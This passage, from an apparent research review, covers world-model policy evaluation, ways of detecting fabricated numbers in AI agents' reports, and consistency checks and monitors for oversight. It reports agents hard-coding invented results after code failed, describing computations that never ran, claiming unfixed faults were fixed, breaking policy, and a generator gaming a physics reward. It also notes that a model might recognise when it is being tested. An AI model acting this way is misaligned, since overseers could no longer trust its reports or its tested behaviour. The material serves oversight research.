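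*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) corrected the world model instead. Its planner had exploited an error in the model, which predicted that a cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp. Training the model on the planner's failures raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4 to 88.6 percent.

Searching doesn't always cause trouble. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, six lost at most 8 percent of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. Jia and colleagues checked whether more searching would help by having the world model rate a series of actions known to work. If the model rates it above everything the planner tried, the planner hadn't searched enough. Too little searching explained 17 of 20 failures when a robot had to push a block into place. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model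 never rated the known solution above what the planner had found, so more searching was unlikely to help.

### When rankings match real trials

Despite these errors, several studies have found that world models rank policies correctly. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of Google's robot policy in a world model built on Veo 2 and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, whereas in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both models made the tasks look easier than they were.

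A ranking can survive either bias if it affects every policy in a similar way. In *DreamTrue*, the predictions of the model without counterfactual training roughly followed

predicted success = 0.919 × real success + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time on a real robot appears to succeed 18 percent of the time in the world model, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time appears to succeed 91 percent. The model produces false successes for the weak policy, but the strong one still scores higher.

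The favorable results also come from tests under easier conditions. Choromanski and colleagues used eight-second runs and had people score the videos. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did badly and the policy versions became harder to tell apart. Ma and colleagues found that a world model's ability to follow actions accurately over long runs mattered more for evaluating policies than short-term visual realism.

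Measured agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. *DreamTrue* reports a rank correlation of 0.937 for its improved model across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Some tasks are easier than others for every policy, so a model can score well partly by predicting which tasks are easy. Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage by comparing policies within each task. The seven models' correlations for success then ranged from −0.307 to 0.597.

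Even a world model with a high rank correlation can misrank the best policies, which is the error that matters most to a developer. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator on eight policies, whose success rates in the simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. One model ranked all eight correctly. The other had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the three best policies by different amounts. Their success rates were 79, 82 and 85 percent in the simulator, but the model's estimates were about 67, 69 and 67 percent. The model ranked the best policy last of the three by a fraction of a point, so a developer who used it to choose a policy would have picked the wrong one.

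## Checking data and claims for fabrication

A developer can check a predicted grasp against a recording of the real one, but when a language-model agent reports on an experiment or simulation, readers often see only the finished text and tables. The agent may have done something different from what it describes, or done nothing and made up plausible numbers. A claim is fabricated if the data, computation or event it reports did not take place as reported.

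### Fabrication by AI agents

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether six coding agents could reproduce the results of 30 published physics papers. Each agent received a paper and instructions, wrote the simulation code from scratch, ran it and saved the results. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, which provided correct numbers for comparison. The instructions prohibited hard-coded results, which are numbers typed into a program instead of calculated by it.

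The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the papers' methods but only 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent scored above 90 percent on all four measures for any paper.

In several tasks, agents invented results after their code failed. They typically began with a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or didn't converge. They then filled the output files with hard-coded values or numbers from a simplified formula or fitted curve, instead of finding the fault. In one task, the agent was meant to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles by building up the chain, then sweeping back and forth along it to refine the result. Its program only repeated the first stage, and its plotting code drew exponential curves with preset decay rates instead of the simulation's output. Some results were wrong by orders of magnitude,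 although the files had the right format.

Qiu and colleagues don't report how often agents did this. They suspect agents drift from their original instructions during long tasks. The study dates from March, so newer models may behave differently.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In the main test, each model had to write a short program, and the program's output was graded as the answer. The researchers also looked for responses in which a model described running a computation that had not taken place, and confirmed ten. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted for climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B.

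The main test alone called for more than 20,000 responses, so confirmed cases of fabrication were rare, and none came from a frontier model. But the search relied on the wording of the responses, so it could have missed a made-up number that came with no description of a computation.

Frontier models sometimes misdescribed their methods. One problem about pollution spreading downwind required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 reported using them, but its calculation used a different set. Someone who read only the description would have thought the model had followed the instructions.

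### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

In October 2026, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues asked in *Beyond fabrication* whether unsupported numbers in agents' papers were invented or were real results in the wrong place. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents had each written 15 papers following up on recent research. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity.

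The papers failed 52 percent of the judge's checks on whether the text matched the code, but only 1 percent of its checks for hard-coded values. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The pass rate depends partly on the judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

The researchers then compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

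- 158 came from the right source.
- 47 matched a number in the files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.
- 6 had no match in the files.

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed. The numbers with no match weren't necessarily invented either, because some came from earlier literature and an agent may have calculated others without saving them.

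The 81 percent figure may overstate how often agents misplaced real results. The agents' files contain so many numbers that about 88 percent of deliberately wrong values also matched something in them. An invented number would therefore often match something by chance, and the researchers could have counted it as misattributed. Some of their examples look like mix-ups, such as a standard deviation that appeared in the paper as an average error. Others could be coincidences, such as a paper that gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit's overhead grew, where the match was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

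### Constraints on reported numbers

Some false numbers contradict other information in the same report, so a reader can find them without seeing the agent's files. The simplest checks concern units and bounds. An energy must be reported in joules or an equivalent unit, not in watts, which measure energy per second. A probability above 1 or a temperature below absolute zero is also an error.

A reported average can also be impossible. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 3.48 is possible, but 3.47 is not. Psychologists use this check, called GRIM, on published papers. It works only if all 25 people answered and nobody could give half a point.

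Numbers in different parts of a report must also agree. If one table lists 48 patients who received a drug and 52 who didn't, another table can't give results for 110 patients in the same trial. But a single contradiction is weak evidence of deception, because such contradictions are common in honest work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

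Testers can also check the order of events, because a result can't exist before the run that produced it. Suppose an agent reports the final accuracy of a training run that ended at 16:10, but it saved the table containing that number at 15:40. The number may come from an earlier run, or the agent may have made it up. The timestamps could also be wrong, since computers' clocks can disagree and copying a file can change its recorded time. A tester should compare times from the same clock, preferably in a log that the agent can't edit.

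Balance equations apply conservation laws to reported amounts. For any substance in a container or region,

amount in + amount produced = amount out + amount used up + increase in storage

Suppose an agent reports an experiment on removing salt from water. It started with 1,000 grams of brine containing 3.5 percent salt and boiled some of the water off. It collected 600 grams of pure water and had 380 grams of brine left, containing 9.8 percent salt.

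| | Total mass | Salt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting brine | 1,000 g | 35.0 g |
| Pure water collected | 600 g | 0 g |
| Remaining brine | 380 g | 37.2 g |
| Difference | 20 g missing | 2.2 g too much |

The missing 20 grams could be steam that escaped. The extra salt is harder to explain, because boiling doesn't make salt. If the masses are accurate to 1 gram and the concentrations to 0.1 percentage points, at most 36.0 grams of salt went in and at least 36.8 grams came out, so measurement error can't account for the difference. Either one of the reported numbers is wrong, or the container already had salt in it.

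A failed balance doesn't show that the agent skipped the experiment, because the agent could have mistyped a number or made a mistake in a real calculation. Ran and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote each chemical reaction correctly but made errors in tracking mass or individual elements across a network of reactions.

A balance can also close when the results are wrong. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analyzed the water balance of large river basins. Climate data divide the Earth into grid cells, and a cell on the coast may be only partly land. The agent did not adjust for this, but its figure looked right because its values were within a few percent of the correct ones.

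A water-balance check might not have caught the mistake. In each cell, rainfall should equal evaporation plus runoff plus the change in stored water. If the data satisfy this in every cell, they also satisfy it after adding the cells together, even if the sum gives some cells too much weight. To find the mistake, a reader would need to check the areas used in the calculation.

### Data computed from the right equations

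Anyone could make the salt figures balance by changing 9.8 percent to 9.2. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (June 2026) showed that a chatbot can produce data that obey much more complicated physics. They used ChatGPT's data-analysis tool to imitate measurements of a transmon qubit, a superconducting circuit used in several quantum computers. The chatbot generated four plots of the kind usual in papers on these devices, all consistent with a single device.

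Well-known equations describe how a transmon behaves, so the chatbot could calculate ideal results and make them look more like laboratory data without having real measurements to copy. Checking data against a physical law can't reveal fabrication if the data were calculated from that law, so this is another case where satisfying a constraint is necessary but not sufficient for truth.

Frolov and Kravchenko also used ChatGPT to alter real data. They started with measurements of a nanowire that showed nothing unusual and had the chatbot add a peak in a strip a few pixels wide. The peak resembled the signature of a Majorana mode, a state that physicists hope to use for quantum computing. One more subtle change made an ordinary measurement appear to show a major discovery. Most of the file was still real, so a detector for generated data might find little to flag.

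Frolov and Kravchenko themselves judged how realistic the data looked and don't report a blind test with other physicists. Their examples show that a chatbot can make convincing figures, but not how often experts would accept them.

Some generated data contain signs that they didn't come from a real device. The equations used to generate them may omit effects that occur in real devices, such as transitions to a transmon's higher energy levels. A careless imitation may also have the wrong number of digits, the wrong interval between readings, or noise that doesn't fit the instrument's settings. As with generated video, better generators may make fewer of these errors.

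Frolov and Kravchenko recommend that researchers share large volumes of primary data, the original files from the instruments. A paper on a quantum device usually shows five to ten datasets, but the study behind it may have produced thousands of files over several months, with records of temperatures, magnetic fields, amplifier settings and times. Each device has its own pattern of peaks and jumps, which should reappear when researchers measure it again.

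Each additional dataset from one device has to agree with all the others. Ten datasets form 45 pairs that a reader can compare, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Someone who adds a false peak to one dataset may therefore have to add matching features to many others.

ChatGPT was bad at keeping long series of data consistent. It lost track of its earlier changes, couldn't reliably restore a previous version, and couldn't take in gigabytes of data at once. These were limits of one chatbot in June, and Frolov and Kravchenko expect models to improve. Coding agents that can work for hours may already be better at keeping many files consistent. The remedy also works only if somebody examines the files.

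Frolov and Kravchenko considered other safeguards less useful. AI companies could add hidden marks to the data their models generate, but a user could switch to another company's model or alter the data afterward. A tamper-proof archive could show that nobody changed a file after it was stored, but someone could still alter the data beforehand. In their view, the strongest test is for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

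### Data that fit too well

Real measurements contain errors, so data that match a law too closely can also look suspicious. A fair coin lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses only about 8 percent of the time. If someone reports ten batches of 100 tosses, each with exactly 50 heads, the chance of getting that result with a fair coin is about 1 in 100 billion. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants were too close to the expected ratios. Scholars still dispute whether anyone falsified the counts.

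Independent measurements of related quantities allow a similar test. Ohm's law relates resistance R to voltage V and current I, so the residual

r = R − V/I

would be zero if all three measurements were perfect. Suppose separate instruments measure the three quantities, each with an error of about 1 percent. The residual should then typically be about √3 percent of the resistance, or 0.0017 ohm for a 0.1-ohm resistor. If it is zero to 15 decimal places in every row, at least one of the columns is probably a calculation from the other two.

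*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared residuals in real and generated data for a short circuit in November. The typical residual was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohm in data from the real circuit. In data from a program written by GPT-5.2, it was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, the size of a computer's rounding error.

The comparison is less clear than it looks from these numbers, because Kimuya and colleagues also describe the real circuit's resistance as calculated from voltage and current. Calculated values can fit perfectly even when the measurements behind them are real. For example, the same experiment's power values matched voltage times current to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

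The real circuit's residual may therefore have come from averaging, for example, rather than from an independent measurement of resistance. Suppose two readings both give 0.9 volts, but the current is 8 amps in one and 9 amps in the other. The average of the two calculated resistances is 0.1063 ohm, while the average voltage divided by the average current is 0.1059 ohm. The results differ even though nobody measured resistance separately.

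A perfect fit is suspicious only if all the quantities are reported as independent measurements. Before drawing a conclusion, a reader needs to know which columns were measured and which were calculated from a formula.

Noise doesn't prove that data are real either. Frolov and Kravchenko had ChatGPT imitate the noise of a common laboratory amplifier, and the result had the same frequency spectrum as the original. Kimuya and colleagues concluded more broadly that language models can't generate valid data for experiments beyond their training, and this result counts against that too. They tested only one circuit with one model, which is too little evidence for a general limit.

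### Language models as auditors

A journal or company that receives thousands of reports might want a language model to check the physics in them. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can tell when a planned experiment is physically impossible. It used 683 written plans for measuring the human body with sensors, of which experts had judged 232 valid, 74 slightly flawed and 377 fatally flawed.

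One fatal flaw is a sampling rate that is too low. A plan might call for 500 readings a second of a muscle signal that contains frequencies up to 500 hertz. Capturing those frequencies requires more than two readings per cycle, or over 1,000 a second. At 500 readings a second, a 400-hertz signal can produce exactly the same readings as a 100-hertz one, and no later processing can tell them apart. Another plan put a 5-millimetre aluminum plate between a radar and the person it was supposed to monitor, where the metal would block the signal.

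Liu and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash with a vote among three answers, had an average F1 score of 53 out of 100 across the three labels. Random guessing would score about 31. A simple keyword search scored 43, although the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers.

The best combination missed 20 percent of the fatal flaws, usually by calling them minor. Across all combinations, models raised false alarms about an average of 21 percent of valid plans. Giving models a report from a rule-checking program reduced false alarms to 14 percent but made them miss more fatal flaws on average.

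Human experts were much better than the models at finding fatal flaws. Liu and colleagues sorted the flaws into 12 kinds, and the experts caught at least 92 percent of every kind. The models did worst when they had to combine several details, for example to work out that a signal would be too weak to detect above the noise. Experts outperformed the models by an average of 50 percentage points on the six least obvious kinds of flaw, compared with 24 points on the six most obvious.

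Liu and colleagues argue that models treat a complete, professional-looking plan as a sign that the experiment will work. The best combination missed 76 fatal flaws. Its answers ignored 41 of them and mentioned the other 35 but treated them as less serious.

The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how well the newest models would do. PhysDox also contains only plans. Fabricated results may be harder to detect than fatally flawed plans, because every such plan contains an error, while invented results for a feasible experiment may contain none.

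### Checking against execution records

Physical checks can't show where a number came from. When an agent did the work, a reader may be able to trace the number through the code, logs and result files. Searching those files for the number isn't enough, because a misattributed number also appears in them. In tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a simple search accepted between 87 and 95 percent of unsupported claims.

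They built a program that also checks whether the number describes the right result:

1. The program takes a number from the paper, along with the words around it or the headings of its table.
2. It finds all the entries in the agent's result files that round to the same number.
3. It scores each match by how many words the entry's label and file name share with the words from the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten nearby numbers that are deliberately wrong.
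5. It certifies the claim if the best score for the reported number passes a cutoff and beats the scores of all ten wrong numbers.

If C is the set of words from the paper and E the set of words from the entry's label and file name, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Suppose C has nine words, E has five, and they share three. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 3/√99, or about 0.30, which is above the cutoff of 0.12.

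One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a results file under a label containing "half chain entropy bits", so it certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting, and it scored below the cutoff, so the program did not certify the number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the paper's text and the three best matches for each number. The percentages below are for the 211 results that people had labeled.

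| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |
| Matching program | 49% | 13% |

The program missed about half of the supported claims in this sample, and it would miss about two-thirds in an ordinary mix of claims. Most of the numbers it failed to certify had a proper source. It often failed because a sentence contained several numbers and was hard to match to one label. A person should therefore check the numbers it fails to certify, but the failure is not evidence of fabrication.

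The method also depends on who wrote the records. In PRBench, agents put invented numbers into result files. If such an agent copied those numbers accurately into a paper, the program could certify them. Running the agent's code again might not help, because a script with preset values would produce the same false results. Someone would have to read the code or check whether the figures used the simulation's output.

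Records from outside the agent's control are stronger evidence. In the main test by Ran and colleagues, the graded answer came from running the model's code, so a false description of a computation couldn't change the answer. A laboratory could similarly have its instruments send readings directly to an archive the agent can't edit.

Even accurate records need interpretation. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that lost access to some climate data and used a different model configuration instead. It logged the change correctly, but the results no longer described the same set of simulations. Kuznetsov and colleagues want datasets to come with machine-readable histories and rules about which comparisons are valid, so that software can catch such changes before anyone uses the results.

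Physical checks and execution records catch different problems:

| Problem | Physical and arithmetic checks | Execution records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents numbers that break a law | Can catch it | Can catch it if the agent didn't write the records |
| The agent invents numbers using the correct equations | Usually miss it | Can catch it if the agent didn't write the records |
| The agent reports a real number from the wrong run | Usually miss it | Can catch it |
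| The agent runs a calculation with the wrong formula | Can catch it if the result breaks a constraint | Miss it if nobody checks the formula in the code |
| The agent puts invented numbers in its own result files | Can catch it if the numbers break a constraint | Miss it if nobody inspects the code |

A reader can apply physical checks to any published table. But checking records requires access to the files, and agents' files can be very large. Even with the complete files for all 135 papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program finished on only 102, mostly because the other papers' files took too long to process or exceeded the available storage.

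## Consistency checks as a means of oversight

An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an AI system's output, such as an engineer choosing between robot policies or an editor reviewing an agent's paper. Overseers need a signal that a particular prediction or report shouldn't be trusted, especially where nobody can judge the answer directly. Consistency checks seem to provide one that is easy to obtain. A beginner at chess can tell that one of Leela's two conflicting ratings is wrong, and a reader can reject an impossible salt balance without repeating the experiment. The signal's usefulness depends on how often it is a false alarm and whether the developer has trained the model to pass the check.

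### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 events are impossible. The first test in the table flags 69 percent of lawful events and about 77 percent of impossible ones, the rates Hristov and colleagues found when they used V-JEPA 2's prediction error as an alarm. The second test is invented and flags 5 percent of lawful events and 90 percent of impossible ones.

| | First test | Second test |
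|---|---|---|
| Impossible events flagged | 77 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Lawful events flagged | 6,831 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged event is impossible | 1.1% | 15% |
| Chance that an unflagged event is impossible | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A flag from the first test raises the probability from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so the overseer has learned almost nothing. Even the second test is wrong about 85 percent of the events it flags. The general rule is

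odds after a flag = odds before × (share of impossible events flagged / share of lawful events flagged)

The ratio in brackets is about 1.1 for the first test and 18 for the second. When only 1 event in 100 is impossible, most flags are right only if the ratio exceeds 99. A test that catches 90 percent of impossible events would therefore have to flag fewer than about 0.9 percent of lawful ones. If half of all events were impossible, 95 percent of the second test's flags would be right.

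The second test could still save a lot of work. Someone who reviewed only the flagged events would look at 585 instead of 10,000 and miss 10 impossible ones. If those 585 were run through another test with the same error rates, the probability that a flagged event is impossible would rise to 77 percent for events flagged twice. That figure holds only when the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which isn't the case for two vision-language models that are both biased toward rising smoke.

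A score that is unreliable as an alarm can still help to choose between videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) used V-JEPA's prediction error to steer and select generated videos, which improved their results on Physics-IQ. *SPAR* (November 2026) describes another selection score, which was tuned on MiniMax H3 and then used with unchanged settings to pick one of three videos by Wan 2.2. Its choices beat random ones on two benchmarks. Candidates made from the same prompt tend to be about equally hard to predict, so comparing them removes much of the variation that causes false alarms. But an overseer can't use a ranking alone to decide when to reject all the candidates, since even the highest-ranked video may be bad.

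### When developers train on the check

Choosing among three videos puts little pressure on a check, but training puts far more because it repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction raises the score. Suppose half of a generator's clips obey physics, and a judge passes all of those and a fifth of the rest, or 60 percent in total. Training on the judge's verdicts might teach the generator to obey physics, or it might teach the generator to make only the kinds of faulty clip that the judge misses. In the second case, the judge could pass every clip while half were still wrong, and the share of faulty clips it catches would have fallen from 80 percent to zero.

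*What about gravity in video generation?* rewarded a generator for constant acceleration by penalizing jerk, the change in acceleration that MotionPhys also measures. Jerk is zero for a falling ball, but it is also zero for an object that has vanished, so the generator learned to make objects disappear. A second reward, for keeping the video's V-JEPA 2 embeddings close to those of a simulated video of the same event, prevented this.

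| Reduction in error after training | Constant acceleration only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Velocity | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Position | 3.9% | 12.4% |

A developer who looked only at acceleration would have chosen the version that makes objects disappear. That version's position error still fell slightly, so objects presumably stayed visible in many of its clips. The repair also lost part of the appeal of consistency checks, because the second reward needs a simulated reference to compare the video against, while the first needs only the generated video.

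### Whether the gains carry over

For *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 generators. People marked, for example, whether objects floated, passed through one another or changed shape for no reason. Li and colleagues used the labels to train a small vision-language model as a judge. Its average score for each generator was within 7 percent of the human average, but that comparison included videos from its training set. On videos outside that set, it disagreed with people on at least 24 percent of the physics questions, although GPT-4o did worse.

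They then trained the video generator OpenSora to raise the judge's score. They report a noticeable improvement, but their evidence is example videos, such as one that no longer flickers. The examples don't show how often the generator's videos improved, or whether another judge would also score them higher.

In *PhyWorld*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained Wan 2.2 to continue real videos, then trained it on 1,000 pairs of videos in which people had rated one video higher than the other. On a scale of 1 to 5, their judge gave the resulting model 3.09 and the original Wan 2.99. The score rose by 0.21 for reflections and shadows, 0.05 for solid objects and 0.01 for liquids.

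This is weak evidence of better physics. The judge was trained on the same pool of human ratings that supplied the training pairs, so it may reward the raters' mistakes as well as their correct judgments. Zhao and colleagues kept 42 of the benchmark's 250 prompts out of training, but they tested on all 250 and didn't report the 42 separately. They also compared the finished model with the original, so some of the gain may come from the first stage of training, which didn't use the ratings. PhyWorld improved from 0.756 to 0.769 on VBench, which played no part in its training, but VBench measures visual quality rather than physics.

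Other results are more encouraging. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes a model trained on the majority verdicts of three vision-language models, which answered 4 to 12 questions about each animation. People's judgments of animations from different stages of training continued to match these verdicts closely, with no clear sign that the trained model was exploiting the vision-language models. *PhyMotion* (2026) found that rewarding physically plausible human movement left general video quality largely intact and increased the resources needed for training by only about 7 percent.

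To find out whether a model has really improved, a developer needs a test that the training didn't use. New prompts aren't enough if the judge scoring them was used in training or learned from the same ratings. For example, a developer who trains on people's ratings of falling objects could hold back a test that tracks momentum in collisions. The developer also has to avoid repeatedly using that test to choose between models, because this gradually turns it into a training target too.

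### Checking an agent's next action

An agent that sends money or deletes files can do harm before anyone reads its report, so some checks run before it acts. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. Its checks were correct, but it only looked for evidence that the action was right.

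Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence that the action is wrong:

1. The agent proposes an action that would change something, such as a payment, and the software holds it back.
2. The agent predicts what the action will accomplish.
3. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before gathering any new evidence.
4. It tests each suspicion by reading messages, records or other data without changing them.
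5. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent drafts a different action. Otherwise the original goes ahead.

Oh and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On the harder tasks, BlackSwan succeeded 84.7 percent of the time. The best earlier result was 69.8 percent, from a method that looks for evidence in favor of an action. An agent with no checks succeeded 58.4 percent of the time.

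They also varied two parts of the method separately, with the model's extended reasoning turned off:

| What the agent looks for | Writes its list before testing | Forms its questions while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the action is wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence that the action is right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped only when the agent had to commit to a list of doubts before testing them. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to resolve easily.

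BlackSwan rejected the action that would have ended the task about seven times as often in tasks that eventually failed (20.7 percent) as in tasks that succeeded (2.9 percent). Some of the successful tasks may have succeeded only because the agent fixed a problem after the rejection, so the 2.9 percent isn't a false-alarm rate. The earlier method rejected the final action less often in failed tasks (1.8 percent) than in successful ones (4.1 percent).

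An agent with BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much to run as one with no checks, depending on the model. The most common remaining error was failing to do something the task required, which is hard to catch by checking proposed actions because the agent never proposes the missing one. The same model proposes the action, lists the suspicions and tests them, so a mistake it doesn't list as a suspicion can go undetected.

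A separate checker may reduce that problem. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, recommend giving an agent's results to a second agent that can't see the first one's reasoning, preferably one based on a different model. The checks include units, uncertainty and physical plausibility. They also recommend fixing the measure of success in advance, so that an agent can't improve its score by changing the measure. They used the approach in six physics projects but haven't measured how many errors it prevents.

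### Rules for recorded events

Other checks apply to the record of a finished run. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, handled simulated customer requests for a phone company. The benchmark scores only the final result, and 231 of the runs failed.

Huang first checked the order of events against rules from the company's policy. One rule prohibits restoring a phone line after a record shows that its contract has ended. The agent saw such a record in 32 runs and restored the line anyway in 30 of them. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

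Huang then checked whether the agent's own information supported its actions. In one run, the agent found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said that plenty of data was left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars. The sale broke none of the policy rules Huang had extracted, but only running out of data would have justified it. More often, the agent told a customer that a fault was fixed although no test had succeeded since its last change. This happened in 123 of the 181 cases where it claimed a fix.

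Checking 19 of the policy rules raised the number of flagged runs from 231 to 391. Adding the support checks raised it to 401, and adding a statistical monitor that looks for signs of trouble during a run raised it to 407, or 89 percent of all runs. An overseer who read every flagged run would therefore save little time. Many of the flags came from skipped troubleshooting steps, which may have harmed nobody. Individual rules are more useful, because an overseer can decide that the rule about restoring an expired line matters and read only the 30 runs it flagged.

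The monitor's results also show why a separate test is needed. After training on the benchmark's verdicts, the monitor caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 forbidden restorations, most of which the benchmark had passed. After training on the restoration rule, it caught 22 of the 30 and raised 42 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms were correct.

For a simple prohibition, software can block the forbidden action instead of only raising an alarm. In Huang's replay of the runs, a program that compared each proposed restoration with the earlier records would have blocked all 30. But such a program can't make an agent perform a skipped step. It also relies on the records, so it would allow the restoration if nobody had recorded the end of the contract.

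Finding no violations doesn't prove that the agent always follows a rule. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message, but the runs covered only 114 different tasks. Huang therefore calculates that the true violation rate could be as high as 2.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Training models to be self-consistent

Developers could also try to remove inconsistencies instead of using them as warnings. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models come from training on one answer at a time. A model that agrees with whatever the user believes may give answers that each look reasonable. The problem appears only when someone compares the answers it gives to users with opposite views.

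They propose turning the kind of relation that Fluri and colleagues used for testing into a training objective. The model answers a group of related questions, and a function φ gives 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximizes

ordinary training score + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because recognizing a contradiction is often easier than writing a correct answer, and it often requires no outside source of truth. They also want to train models to describe their own behavior accurately. An overseer could then learn from a model's own account which requests it would refuse or how often it makes mistakes.

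The main objection is that a consistent model can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 40 percent chance that it stays dry, and the first figure is right. Training could correct the second figure to 10 percent, or it could lower the first to 60 percent, which would make both answers wrong. Either change would bring φ to 0. The overseer could tell from the original answers that something was wrong, but after the second change could no longer tell this from φ. OneWorld's training similarly made a model's video futures more consistent but hardly more accurate.

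Pres and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague, overcautious answers. Their remedy is to combine consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. This should work best where developers have correct answers to train on, but overseers most need help where nobody has them. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users, a tendency it was meant to reduce.

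They also worry that very strong consistency training might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, including how developers train and test it. Such a model might recognize when it is being tested, which would make its behavior during tests a less reliable guide to its behavior elsewhere.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. Unlike a video generator, this world model is one that people can inspect and reason about. The proposal remains a research programme, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded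 work on it under the name Safeguarded AI.

Huang's blocking program provides such a guarantee on a small scale. If every request to restore a line goes through the program, and the program keeps all earlier records, the agent can't restore a line after its contract has been recorded as ended. Huang can state this guarantee exactly because it concerns recorded events. He lists the corresponding claim about the contracts themselves as unproved, because none of his checks can determine whether a contract has really ended.

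The same limit applies to any guarantee of this kind. In the earlier example, a car approaches a van at 20 metres per second. If the world model covers only dry roads, a verifier can prove that the car will stop in time. On a wet road the car hits the van, even though the proof contains no mistake. If the world model also covered wet roads, the car would have to stay below about 17 metres per second, or about 8 if it covered ice as well.

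Adding more conditions can't cover the ones that nobody thought of. The total risk satisfies

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that the world model is wrong

Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm to one in a million if the world model is correct, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The bound on the total risk is still about 1 percent. Consistency tests could reduce the risk from model errors by exposing faulty world models before anyone relies on them. But a world model can obey every law of motion and still describe the road surface incorrectly, so someone also has to compare it with the real road.
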